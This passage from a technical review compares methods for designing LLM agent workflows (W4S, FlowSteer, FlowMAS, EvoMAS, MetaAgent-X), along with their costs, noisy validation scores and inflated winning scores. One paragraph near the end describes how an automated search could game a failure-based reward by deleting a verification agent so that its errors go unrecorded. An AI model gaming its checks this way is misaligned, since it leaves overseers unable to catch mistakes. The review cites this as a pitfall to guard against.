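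The three revisions in the example would then get weights of 1, 3.5 and 12.2. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because the printed formula amounts to plain supervised tuning. The researchers tested that separately with the same model and data, and it scored 57.2% on GSM-Hard, against 76.6% for their own method.

Even in the usual form, a revision with zero reward has a weight of 1, so the designer learns a little from its failures as if they were examples to follow. Each revision's weight also depends only on its own reward, so the version that scored 55 would get no credit if it contained the idea that later produced the 62. This weighted imitation of single revisions falls short of learning to plan a sequence.

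### What W4S gained

The trained designer made ten revisions per question set, writing one candidate workflow each time. AFlow ran for 20 rounds and Meta Agent Search for 30, both with GPT-4o as the designer. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, executed every workflow in the table.

| Question set | Best search method | W4S, untrained designer | W4S, plain imitation | W4S, reward-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
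| DROP | 82.0 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 87.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 59.2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| MBPP | 83.9 | 86.0 | 72.4 | 86.8 |
| GSM-Hard | 52.5 | 60.6 | 57.2 | 76.6 |
| MATH | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.9 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (not in training) | 42.0 | 39.8 | 39.6 | 45.9 |
| HumanEval (not in training) | 92.1 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 95.4 |

The gain over search is 24.1 points on GSM-Hard and 2.9 on MBPP. GSM-Hard replaces the small numbers in school word problems with large ones, so much of the difficulty is arithmetic. The workflow W4S found has the executor write five Python programs, runs them, and takes the most common result. It scored about the same with three executors from 2024 (76.6% with GPT-4o-mini, 77.6% with GPT-4o and 78.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet), which suggests that the Python interpreter matters more here than the model.

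An untrained 7B designer beat both search methods on six of the seven sets. A good part of W4S's lead therefore comes from its setup, including the helpers and the examples of wrong answers. Training added 5.1 points on average, or 3.3 without GSM-Hard. On MBPP it added less than a point, about three problems out of 341.

In a second experiment, Nie and colleagues used the older GPT-3.5 as the executor, trained the designer on two sets of school mathematics problems and tested it on three others. It scored 86.5% on GSM8K, against 76.8% for AFlow, and 61.8% on GSM-Hard, against 40.6%. These results show transfer between mathematics problem sets with a common origin.

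### What "one GPU hour" leaves out

According to the abstract, training the designer took one GPU hour (half an hour on two Nvidia H100s). That figure excludes the GPT-4o-mini calls that ran and scored the candidates for the training data, which cost about $10 to $20 per question set, or $50 to $100 for all five. The researchers' cost comparison on HumanEval includes neither the GPU time nor these calls.

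| Method | Design time (minutes) | Design calls | Scoring candidates | Three runs on the test set | Total | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | 131 | $11.3 | $9.0 | $0.6 | $20.9 | 90.8% |
| AFlow | 61 | $0.6 | $0.4 | $0.3 | $1.3 | 92.1% |
| W4S | 33 | $0 | $0.4 | $0.5 | $0.9 | 95.4% |

W4S's design calls cost nothing in this table because the 7B model runs on the laboratory's own hardware. On tasks as small as HumanEval, W4S saves about $0.60 in design compared with AFlow, so it would take roughly 80 to 170 such tasks to recover the cost of the training data. With larger validation sets, it would take fewer. Running W4S's workflow three times over the 131 test problems costs $0.20 more than running AFlow's, which cancels the saving on design after about 1,200 questions. W4S also solves about four more of the 131 problems, which may justify the extra cost.

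### Editing a graph one piece at a time

A W4S designer rewrites the whole program at every step and gets one score for all its changes. *FlowSteer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses much smaller steps. Its designer, a small model, builds a graph of operators for a single question. In each turn it may add, delete or replace one operator, write an operator's prompt, or add a loop, a condition or parallel branches. The twelve operators cover planning, solving, checking, revising, voting and formatting.

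An environment called the Workflow Canvas stores the graph and checks each edit. It reports whether the edit worked and, if not, why it failed and how to repair it. The designer stops when it issues a "finish" action or runs out of turns, and the executor then runs the completed graph. Unlike W4S's scores, this feedback needs no labelled questions, so the designer can use it on a question with no known answer. But the feedback gives the designer much less information about whether the workflow's answer is right.

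Zhang, Liu and colleagues train the designer by reinforcement learning (GRPO) and keep the executor, GPT-OSS-120B, frozen. They change standard GRPO in two main ways. A mask keeps the Canvas's messages out of the updates, so the designer learns only from text it wrote. The designer also gets no reward for a correct answer until its graph passes a structural check, which discourages it from finishing early with a trivial graph. Averaged over all question sets, workflows from an untrained designer beat a plain GPT-4o-mini call by 6.0 points, standard GRPO raised the lead to 9.5, and the modified version raised it to 16.4.

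The next table shows results on seven of the twelve question sets, with GPT-4o-mini as the executor. The designer had no training on the last three. The "one-shot" column shows results for a variant that generates the entire graph at once.

| Question set | Plain call | AFlow | FlowSteer, one-shot | FlowSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.0 | 94.5 | 91.4 | 96.1 |
| MATH | 60.9 | 70.3 | 75.0 | 81.3 |
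| HumanEval | 82.8 | 90.6 | 88.3 | 93.0 |
| MBPP | 64.8 | 83.2 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| APPS (programming) | 40.6 | 43.0 | 38.8 | 49.2 |
| DS-1000 (data science code) | 45.3 | 53.9 | 41.4 | 58.6 |

Each set has 128 questions, except AIME, which has 30. The lead over AFlow is 14 questions on MATH, four on AIME, and one or two on MBPP. Step-by-step editing seems to help a great deal compared with the one-shot variant, but the comparison probably overstates the benefit because that variant is weak. It does worse than a plain LLM call on four of these seven sets, and ScoreFlow's one-shot generator beat AFlow, so a one-shot designer can do far better.

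The trained designer also works with newer executors without further training. Averaged over the twelve sets, scores rose from 78.4% without FlowSteer to 87.2% with it for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and from 77.5% to 86.9% for Gemini 3 Flash (2025). The small Qwen3.5-9B (2026), the weakest of the three, gained the most, rising from 60.6% to 76.8%.

### Sampling workflows in proportion to reward

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowMAS*, also build a workflow piece by piece, though their designer gets no feedback between steps once training is over. Their interest is in variety. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on one high-scoring design, whereas FlowMAS trains a *generative flow network* (GFlowNet), a method that researchers first used to propose varied molecules in drug discovery. It learns to produce each workflow with a probability proportional to its reward:

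$$P(W) \propto R(W)$$

If two workflows have rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, the network should produce the first 1.5 times as often as the second. In FlowMAS, the reward is the workflow's score minus a cost penalty, with a floor of zero. BayesFlow also samples from a distribution that favours high scores, but it uses an untrained model.

Generative flow networks get their name from picturing probability as water. All of it starts at the empty graph and divides among the possible first operators, then among the possible second ones, and so on. Training adjusts the network until the flow into each unfinished workflow equals the flow out of it, and the flow into each finished workflow matches its reward.

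The final reward is a weak signal of whether an early choice was good, so Wang, Liang and colleagues add three smaller rewards along the way. The first is for reaching unfamiliar graphs. The second applies where several operators feed into one, and is higher when their outputs differ from each other. The third measures whether those outputs are more useful together than separately, by converting them and the correct answer to vectors and comparing these by cosine similarity. For two outputs, the formula simplifies to the combined output's similarity to the answer minus that of the better single output. For three or more, it can subtract more than the best single output's similarity, which lowers the reward. Cosine similarity is also a crude measure when the correct answer is a number.

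The table gives averages over the six usual question sets, with five runs per method.

| Executor | Plain call | AFlow | MaAS | FlowMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 56.5 | 67.6 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 71.5 | 77.3 | 79.5 | 81.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B (2026) | 79.1 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 86.9 |

FlowMAS leads MaAS by two to three points. FlowMAS's gain over a plain call falls from 14 points with the weakest executor to about eight with the strongest. The smaller rewards account for much of its lead over MaAS. Without them, and with Llama as the executor, the GFlowNet scored 62.8 on HumanEval, 82.9 on GSM8K and 67.3 on HotpotQA, against 62.7, 85.0 and 70.3 for MaAS. Sampling in proportion to reward was therefore no better on its own than MaAS.

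Wang, Liang and colleagues also tested how the method is affected by useless operators, such as one that writes a story based on the problem. As they expanded the list from 10 to 20 operators, FlowMAS's HumanEval score fell from 69.6% to 65.6% and AFlow's from 65.1% to 58.8%. In FlowSteer, by contrast, expanding the library from 4 to 14 operators raised the overall score from 63.6 to 74.6, presumably because the added operators were useful.

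### Rebuilding the workflow during the run

All of these designers finish the workflow before the executor starts on the answer. That suits a mathematics problem, but research tasks often change as evidence comes in. *EvoMAS* (Xu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) builds a new workflow for each stage of a task. In one example, the task is to work out how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to cover the shortest distance between the Earth and the Moon at his usual pace. EvoMAS looks up the pace in the first stage, finds the distance in the second and does the calculation in the third.

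After each stage, an evaluator checks the result, and a planner either moves on to the next subtask or repeats the current one with notes on what went wrong. A small trained network, the adapter, then reads a summary of progress and picks agents from a fixed pool of seven to form a new workflow of up to three layers. The pool includes a web searcher, a web browser, an agent that refines earlier answers and one that signals the system to stop.

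Training updates only the adapter. It makes all the choices the adapter made along the way more likely if the final answer is right, and gives them no reward otherwise, so the adapter learns nothing from very hard tasks where every attempt fails. Adding a reward based on the evaluator's judgement gave EvoMAS its first correct answers on such tasks, though each of those tests had only four questions.

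The main evaluation used the 2024 models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on GAIA (assistant tasks), HLE (Humanity's Last Exam, expert-level questions) and DeepResearcher (research questions). The paper reports percentages, but counts are clearer for such small test sets. The GAIA counts below are inferred from the percentages.

| Question set | Questions | GPT-4o alone | MaAS | EvoMAS, 4 agents | EvoMAS, 7 agents |
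|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| GAIA level 2 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| HLE | 10 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepResearcher | 10 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 43 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 27 |

The published average of 65.0% against 34.8% for MaAS comes from these 43 questions. The total of 27 correct answers against 14 is probably too large a gap for chance alone, but the lead on HLE is one question. HLE questions were chosen because leading models failed them, so plain GPT-4o's three out of ten suggests an easier sample than usual. Xu, Ke and colleagues split each set into training and evaluation questions, with no separate validation set. If they used the evaluation questions to choose settings or decide when to stop training, the scores are too high.

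The benefit of rebuilding the workflow is also hard to isolate. The evaluator has its own web research and analysis tools, and its feedback goes to the agents in the next stage, so the evaluator could supply missing facts as well as judge answers. When the researchers kept the workflow fixed and added only the planning and evaluation steps, scores rose on both GAIA and HLE.

### Training the designer and the executor together

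Every system described so far leaves the executor unchanged. *MetaAgent-X* (2026) argues that a frozen executor limits what any designer can achieve and never learns to play the roles it receives. Its method trains one small model, Qwen3 (2025) with 4 or 8 billion parameters, as both designer and executor. The model first imitates about 3,000 designs and 8,000 executions by the much stronger DeepSeek-V3.2, all from attempts that reached the right answer, and is then trained with reinforcement learning.

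A workflow can fail because of its design or its execution. To separate the two, the model writes four designs for each question and runs each one four times. Training compares the designs by their average scores. If they succeed in three, two, two and one of their runs, the first scores 0.75 against a mean of 0.5 and becomes more likely. Training compares the executions individually, with all sixteen runs in one group. The separation is incomplete because a run that fails under a bad design still counts against the executor.

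The designer and executor also disrupt each other's training, because each has to adapt to a partner that keeps changing. Updating both at once worked at first, but the model then collapsed into producing repeated meaningless text. The researchers therefore train the executor for 30 steps, then the designer for 30, and repeat. Switching at every step also led to collapse. The table shows the 8B model's average scores on three mathematics sets and three coding sets. The first row is calculated from the published scores for the model before reinforcement learning.

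| Role trained by reinforcement learning | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 27.0 | 37.3 |
| Both at once | 25.2 | 36.7 |
| Designer only | 27.5 | 38.6 |
| Executor only | 30.7 | 39.6 |
| Alternating | 32.0 | 44.8 |

Training the designer alone, as the other systems do, added about one point. Training the executor alone helped more, especially on code, and alternating between the two helped most. FlowSteer gained far more from training only a designer, but its executor was a stronger model and its designer had not first been trained by imitation.

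The 8B model averaged 38.3% on the six sets, against 27.2% for plain Qwen3-8B and 32.2% for MaAS. The 4B model averaged 34.2%, against 21.4% for the plain model and 24.0% for MaAS. A single agent trained by reinforcement learning on the same mix of questions reached 29.1% at 8B and 29.0% at 4B. This agent apparently did not get the DeepSeek examples, which raised the 8B model to 32.2% before any reinforcement learning, so part of the gap comes from its weaker start. The "up to 21.7%" gain in the abstract matches the improvement over a plain call on AIME 2024, from 18.3% to 40.0%, where MaAS scored 45.8%.

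Some of the supporting tests use very few questions. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 33.3% with eight designs run once each and 40.0% with four designs run four times each. The researchers conclude that repeated runs give a better estimate of a design's quality. But the difference is two problems out of 30, and the second setup had twice as many runs to learn from.

Before training anything, the researchers also tested whether workflows help a strong model. DeepSeek solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (63.3%) directly and 20 (66.7%) when its prompt asked it to write and run a workflow first. They take this one-problem gain as a sign that workflows are useful for more than weak models.

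## How much feedback and how many trial runs each method needs

All the methods described so far find better workflows by running candidates and checking the results. Before choosing one, a team needs to know how many checked examples it has, whether it can still check answers after deployment, and how many trial runs it can make. The table compares five methods on these points, using the settings in their papers. Here $m$ is the number of labelled questions available for design, and the last column sets it to 123, a fifth of the 617 MATH problems that Zhang and colleagues selected.

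| Method | Labelled data | Feedback | Stage that uses it | Workflow runs | Runs at $m$ = 123 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | One question set per task | One score per workflow | Design | $30m$ | 3,690 |
| AFlow | One question set per task | Score, plus wrong answers beside the correct ones | Design | Up to $100m$ | 12,300 |
| ScoreFlow | One question set per benchmark | A score for each workflow on its own question | Training | Up to $72m$ | 8,856 |
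| W4S | Five question sets for training, then one per new task | Score from one half of the set, wrong answers from the other | Training and design | $50m$ per training set, $10m$ per new task | 6,150 and 1,230 |
| FlowReasoner | Test cases for every question, including new ones | Share of tests passed | Training and use | Up to 30 per question in use | Depends on use |

### Where the counts come from

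Meta Agent Search writes 30 workflows and usually runs each one once per validation question, which takes 3,840 runs for a set of 128 questions. When there were very few questions, Hu and colleagues repeated the runs, so the ARC search took 2,500 runs and the GPQA search took 4,800.

AFlow runs for 20 rounds with five runs per question in each, a total of $20 \times 5 \times m = 100m$ runs for $m$ questions. ScoreFlow runs for three rounds of eight workflows, each scored three times, a total of $3 \times 8 \times 3 \times m = 72m$ runs. It isn't clear from the paper that workflows are scored three times on the two reading datasets. With one scoring, the total would be $24m$.

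W4S makes ten revisions for a new task, which takes $10m$ runs if it runs each revision once on each of $m$ questions. Collecting its training data took more runs, up to 29,450, because the designer wrote five candidates at each of up to ten steps on five question sets, which have 589 validation questions in total.

The ten rounds of three runs that Gao and colleagues use in FlowReasoner come to 30 runs per question, for as long as the system is in use. AFlow pays for its search once and then needs one run per question. If $n$ is the number of questions after deployment, the two methods have used the same number of runs when

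$$100m + n = 30n, \quad \text{so} \quad n \approx 3.4m$$

With 123 validation questions, FlowReasoner overtakes AFlow in total runs after about 424 questions. The usual benchmarks have four test questions for each validation question, so FlowReasoner has used more runs by the end of the test. On MBPP, with 86 validation and 341 test problems, AFlow uses at most 8,941 runs in total and FlowReasoner up to 10,230. After 10,000 real questions, with $m$ = 123, AFlow's total would be 22,300 and FlowReasoner's up to 300,000.

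### What the counts leave out

AFlow's figure is an upper limit, because the search can stop early and its filter for high-variance questions can shrink the validation set. The figure excludes the $5m$ runs that the filter needs at the start. The table also leaves out the broken workflows that ScoreFlow discards and replaces, and the runs used to produce FlowReasoner's about 1,400 training examples.

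The amount of work per run also varies. The workflow that W4S found for GSM-Hard has the executor generate five programs. Its MMLU-Pro workflow usually has three experts write five answers each and then revises all fifteen, for 30 responses per question.

Nie and colleagues published costs for HumanEval that allow a rough check on the counts. They report the cost of scoring the candidates and the cost of running the final workflow three times on the 131 test problems. Dividing the scoring cost by the final workflow's cost per run gives an estimate of the number of scoring runs. For W4S the estimate is about 310, close to the 330 that the formula gives for 33 validation problems. For AFlow it is about 520, far below the ceiling of 3,300. For Meta Agent Search it is about 5,900, against 990 in the formula. The early candidates may have cost more or less to run than the final workflow, which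 would distort these estimates. Even so, AFlow probably used far fewer runs than its settings allow, and many of the designs that Meta Agent Search tried and discarded must have been expensive to run.

### How much each run reveals

The same number of runs can produce very different amounts of information. Meta Agent Search runs a workflow on 123 questions and gives its designer one number, which can take only 124 values. ScoreFlow scores each workflow it writes separately, which gives 984 scores per round on 123 questions, and it can train on any pair of workflows whose scores differ.

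A designer can use wrong answers to find problems to fix, such as incorrect formatting or a recurring arithmetic slip. But it also risks overfitting to them, which W4S guards against by splitting its validation set. AFlow has no such split, so its meta-agent reads failed questions and their expected answers from the same set that AFlow uses for scoring.

Unit tests are the most informative kind of feedback here, since a program can run them without a person or a model judging the result. But workflows often still need tests after they are designed. The MBPP workflows that AFlow and W4S found both test their programs before answering, so they need at least one test with every new question, although the table lists the two methods as using feedback only at earlier stages.

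### The noise in a validation score

Suppose a workflow would solve a fraction $p$ of all questions of some kind. Its score on $m$ randomly chosen questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $m = 123$, the standard error is 0.041, or about four percentage points. A workflow whose true score is 70% will score below 66% or above 74% about a third of the time.

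AFlow runs each workflow five times, but on the same questions, which helps less than one might expect. If the executor has a chance $p_i$ of solving question $i$, and the search runs each question $r$ times, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{r}\right]$$

The first term comes from the choice of questions, and repeated runs don't reduce it. The second comes from randomness in the executor's answers to each question, and $r$ repeats divide it by $r$. If the executor always solves the same 70% of the questions and never solves the rest, five runs leave the standard error at 4.1 points. If it has a 70% chance of solving each question, five runs cut the error to 1.8 points. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, where a model mostly repeats its answers, so their experiments are probably closer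 to the first case. Their filter for high-variance questions moves the set towards the second case.

The choice of questions can affect scores a lot. Wang and colleagues published validation and test scores for ScoreFlow and three other ways of training its generator. On MATH, all four versions scored five to eight points lower on the validation questions than on the test questions, even though the generator had trained on the validation questions. On HumanEval, they scored seven to nine points lower on validation. The validation questions were probably harder.

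A hard set of questions lowers every workflow's score, so part of this noise cancels when a search compares two workflows on the same questions. The rest depends on how often the two disagree. If they are equally accurate, and exactly one of them is right on a fraction $d$ of the $m$ questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{d/m}$. With $d = 0.2$ and $m = 123$, the standard error is again about four points.

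Many edits that a search records as improvements raise the score by much less than this. AFlow's last successful edit on GSM8K raised the score from 93.3 to 93.5, which is half a question out of 264. At the same rate of disagreement, the search would need about 890 questions for a three-point difference to be twice its standard error, and AFlow's full schedule would then take 89,000 runs.

### Why the winner's score is too high

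Keeping the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. Suppose a search produces 20 workflows that would each solve 70% of questions in the long run. If the errors in their scores are independent and roughly normal, the highest score will be, on average, 1.87 standard errors above 70%. On a 123-question test, that is almost 78%, but the winning workflow would still solve only about 70% of new questions.

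The next table extends the calculation to other numbers of candidates. The last column is more realistic because it assumes that all candidates answer the same questions and that any two disagree on about a fifth of those questions.

| Equally good candidates | Similar to | Overstatement, independent errors | Overstatement, shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One step of W4S's data collection | 4.8 points | 3.4 points |
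| 20 | AFlow | 7.7 points | 5.5 points |
| 30 | Meta Agent Search | 8.4 points | 6.0 points |
| 100 | A long search | 10.4 points | 7.3 points |

Differences in quality among real candidates make the overstatement smaller, and so do AFlow's repeated runs. A separate test set gives an unbiased score for the workflow that the search selected, but it can't recover a better workflow that the search rejected. If one of the 20 workflows has a true solve rate of 73% and the other 19 have a rate of 70%, the better one gets the top score only about one time in six when the errors are independent.

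Selection also adds noise to the training data. At the first step of a W4S sequence, five candidates compete with the example workflow. If all six are equally good, the highest-scoring of the five still beats the example five times out of six, ignoring ties, and earns the full reward by luck. The reward is based on only half of the validation set, so the noise is larger than the figures above suggest.

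A search can reduce the problem by rescoring its best few workflows on questions it has not used and choosing among them using the new scores. This adds runs for only a few candidates, but it requires holding back some labelled questions, and many teams already have too few.

### Blaming a particular step

A score can show that a workflow failed, but not which step caused the failure. If one of a workflow's ten steps is at fault, a designer that picks a step at random will need ten tries on average to edit the right one, while a designer that identifies the faulty step a third of the time will need three. Each try in AFlow takes up to $5m$ runs. FlowBot passes written criticisms backwards through the steps, which is one way to find the fault.

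Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows*, train a separate 4-billion-parameter model, AEA-4B, to find *decisive errors*, which are steps in a failed run where a different action would have made the run succeed. The model reads the record of a run, names the agent and the step at fault, and suggests a correction.

This still takes labelled data, but the labels describe runs instead of answers. The researchers ran automatically built teams of agents on four benchmarks. Claude Opus 4 marked the failing agent and step in each record, and five human experts checked and corrected its labels. AEA-4B was then trained by reinforcement learning. The reward was 40% for naming the right agent, 30% for rating the severity of the failure, 20% for proposing a substantial correction, and 10% for complete reasoning.

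On Who&When, a set of failed multi-agent runs with known causes, AEA-4B named the right agent in 60.8% of cases and the right step in 32.7% when it read the whole record at once. GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, scored 50.0% and 31.0%. Most of the published percentages are multiples of 1/126, which suggests 126 test cases, so the lead on steps is only about two cases. The listed reward has no part for naming the right step, which may partly explain this small lead. Who&When was also one of the four sources of training data, so AEA-4B may do worse on unfamiliar systems.

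Feedback that assigns blame for failures seems to help even when the blame is imperfect. The researchers gave a team of GPT-4o agents different kinds of feedback on its runs, and the table shows the percentage of problems solved with each.

| Feedback | HumanEval | DataBench (questions about data tables) | Chemistry | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 30.7 | 70.7 | 23.3 | 54.1 |
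| Retry without feedback | 92.1 | 31.5 | 71.2 | 22.0 | 54.2 |
| Generic message | 93.0 | 32.3 | 72.0 | 24.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o's review of its own run | 94.5 | 27.7 | 65.9 | 30.0 | 54.5 |
| AEA-4B | 96.3 | 35.0 | 73.2 | 40.0 | 61.1 |

A retry or a generic message added about a point at most, so the extra computation does not explain the seven points that AEA-4B added. More than half of that gain comes from AIME, where the team solved 12 of 30 problems instead of seven. The paper also gives a second DataBench score of 31.2 for the same setup, which would reduce the average gain to about six points.

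AEA-4B corrects a single run without changing the workflow for the next question. Ye and colleagues did not test it inside a search such as AFlow's. A search could collect AEA-4B's verdicts over many failed runs and edit the step flagged most often, so one wrong verdict would matter less.

### When no reliable checker exists

Many real tasks, such as writing a report, have no list of correct answers or set of tests. A model can judge the output instead, but models seem to be poor judges of their own work. In the table above, GPT-4o's reviews of its own runs lowered two of the four scores. Ye and colleagues found that models tended to rate their own runs highly even when the runs had failed. Reviewing its own runs also cut the number of AIME 2024 problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved from 12 to five.

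The harm an unreliable checker does to a search depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whichever workflow wrote them. A workflow that is right 70% of the time scores $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 72\%$, and one that is right 65% of the time scores 69%. The ranking is still correct, but the gap has shrunk from five points to three, so the search needs almost three times as many questions to detect the gap.

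The harm is greater if one workflow's wrong answers are more convincing. A third workflow might be right only 60% of the time but end with a call that polishes its answer, so that the checker accepts 60% of its wrong answers along with 90% of its right ones. It would score $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 78\%$ and win. More runs would reduce the noise but not the bias. A longer search would make the problem worse, because it has more chances to find workflows that the checker overrates.

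In ten experiments where language models wrote and improved programs for computer systems, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025, *Let the Barbarians In*) also found that the solutions were "only as strong as their evaluators". They recommend this kind of search for system performance because the solutions are easy to check. A load balancer, for example, either schedules every task or doesn't, and a simulator can measure its speed with little compute. They also found that feedback should be detailed enough to guide the next change, but not so detailed that the program is fitted to the test cases.

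One of the ten experiments evolved a multi-agent system using a catalogue of ways in which such systems fail. This feedback is more specific than a score, but a search can game it. If the search penalises a system each time its verification agent misses an error, for example, it could raise the score by deleting that agent. The system would then record no verification failures, but nothing would catch its mistakes. Checking the final answers as well, where possible, closes this loophole.

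Cheng and colleagues report a 7% improvement for the multi-agent system. But they ran each search only three times, and with GPT-5 the three search programs they compared averaged 0.33, 0.29 and 0.27, while the human-designed system scored 0.38. The 0.33 average has a spread of ±0.15, so the reported improvement probably comes from one good run.

The three search programs also check candidates differently. OpenEvolve scores every new program in full and has no separate test of correctness. ShinkaEvolve builds only on programs that pass such a test, which excludes those that are fast but broken. GEPA first tries a new program on a few examples and runs the full validation only if its score on them improves. This saves runs on bad candidates, but a test this small will also reject some good ones by chance.

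## Whether longer search learns anything and repays its cost

A 30-round search can find a good workflow because the designer learns from its earlier attempts, or because the best of 30 attempts is usually better than the first. Showing the designer its earlier attempts costs money and helps only if it learns from them. Comparing the search with *independent sampling* shows whether the designer is learning. In independent sampling, the designer writes every workflow from the same prompt, which contains none of its earlier workflows.

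### Three versions of the designer's prompt

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, compared three versions of Meta Agent Search that differed only in which designs the prompt contained. All three kept the original set-up, with GPT-4o as the designer, GPT-3.5 as the executor and 30 rounds. The first version showed all past designs with their scores, as Hu and colleagues had done. The second showed only the seven hand-made starting designs, so each new design was sampled independently of earlier ones. The third showed the seven best designs so far.

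Each search scored its candidates on 128 questions (32 for GPQA), as in the original paper. The test sets were smaller than the original paper's, with 200 questions each (160 for GPQA). The table gives test scores averaged over three searches.

| Question set | Best starting design | All past designs | Seven starting designs | Seven best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
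| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Independent sampling scored 3.6 points higher on average than the search with the full history. Most of that difference comes from MGSM, where the gap is 10.6 points. The gap averages 1.3 points on the other three sets. If the spreads published with the scores are standard deviations over the three searches, the MGSM gap is about two standard errors. This is only moderate evidence that a full history lowers scores, but the table contains no evidence that it raises them.

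El and colleagues conclude that showing the seven best designs improves on independent sampling, but their results support this only on the questions used for the search. There, the 15 best designs averaged 53.1 with this version, 51.2 with independent sampling and 44.0 with the full history. On the test questions, the version shown the seven best designs scored higher than independent sampling on two sets, lower on two, and 0.7 points lower overall.

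The full history also led to more bad programs. On MGSM, the best 15 of its 30 designs averaged 22.4 on the search questions, against 39.8 for independent sampling. Using the full history costs more too, because the prompt grows every round. By round 30 the prompt holds 36 designs instead of seven, and over the whole search the prompts contain about three times as many designs in total.

These searches also scored below the results that Hu and colleagues published for the same method and models. They averaged 71.9 on DROP, against 79.4 in the published results, and 41.2 on MGSM, against 53.4, with smaller gaps on the other two sets. The scores of the best hand-made designs differed by at most 3.1 points between the two papers. The test questions were not the same, but the 12-point gap on MGSM suggests that the result of one search is a poor predictor of the next.

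### Thirty designs that solve the same questions

If the workflows that a search discards solved different questions from the winner, a team could keep several and choose among them. El and colleagues tested this by using cosine similarity to compare the designs' scores on the search questions. The designs mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions, and they overlapped more when the prompt showed the seven best designs than when designs were sampled independently. Showing the full history gave the least similar designs, but partly because those designs were weak. Cosine similarity is high for designs that succeed on the same questions, so poor designs look distinctive.

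The researchers also measured *coverage*, the share of questions that at least one design answered correctly, over all 90 designs from three searches. Average coverage was 95.9% with independent sampling, 94.2% with the full history, and 94.4% with the seven best designs. Independent sampling's lead over the full history comes mostly from MGSM, where it covered eight more of the 128 questions. On MMLU, it had the lowest coverage, by two questions.

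Coverage this high is weak evidence of ability. MMLU and GPQA questions have four options, so 90 programs guessing at random would cover practically all of them. A team would also need a way to tell which of the 90 answers to trust.

### Other comparisons with independent sampling

Nie and colleagues had reported a similar result in an appendix to the W4S paper. They had Meta Agent Search's designer model write 30 workflows independently of one another and compared them on MGSM with the 30 workflows from a normal search. The best workflow from the normal search was no more accurate than the best independent one. The comparison covers one search method and one question set, and it uses the highest test scores, which luck inflates in both groups.

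*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) extended the comparison to a newer executor, GPT-4.1-nano (2025), and a second search method, the evolutionary system from *ShinkaEvolve* (2025). Each method designed workflows on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, and the researchers tested them on AIME 2025. Independent sampling had the smallest budget, with 50 scored workflows compared with about 60 for ShinkaEvolve and up to 90 for Meta Agent Search.

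Gideoni and colleagues reran the chosen workflows ten times and found a 0.49 probability that ShinkaEvolve's would beat the independently sampled one in a given run. Rescoring the most promising independent samples with more repetitions before choosing made a bigger difference, and the resulting workflow beat every workflow that the searches had found without this step.

### What defenders of search can reply

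Zhang and colleagues could accept all of these results, because AFlow never shows its designer the full history, and the failure of designers that do see it does not show that AFlow's tree fails too. However, their ablation removed the operators and kept the tree. They did not compare 20 rounds of tree search with 20 independent workflows written by the same designer with the same operators, which would settle whether the tree helps.

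*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest available test. Models planned workflows for disaster response by connecting tools such as flood mapping and damage assessment. With GPT-4o-mini, a tree search produced at least one correct plan for 153 of 183 tasks, while independent sampling did so for 139 at about the same cost. But the two methods used different prompts. With the tree search's prompt, independent sampling reached 154. The tree search was also independent sampling in practice, since none of its requests depended on an earlier plan.

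Chen and colleagues tried a more elaborate tree search that did build on earlier steps. With GPT-4o-mini it solved 146 tasks, not significantly different from 139. With Qwen3.5-9B (2026) it solved 147 in each of two runs, while independent sampling solved 159 and 162. These searches are indirect evidence about AFlow, because each looks for a plan for one task, whereas AFlow improves one workflow over a whole validation set.

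Another reply is that a search should choose good parents to build on. In El and colleagues' experiments, this produced better candidates during the search than independent sampling did, but no better test scores. *ShinkaEvolve* reports that on circle packing, choosing parents by score beat always starting from the initial program. The goal in circle packing is to fit circles into a square with the largest possible total radius. Gideoni and colleagues also found independent sampling slightly worse on that problem. A program can calculate the total radius exactly, so a better score there always means a better solution. A workflow's score is noisy, so the parent with the highest score may only have been lucky.

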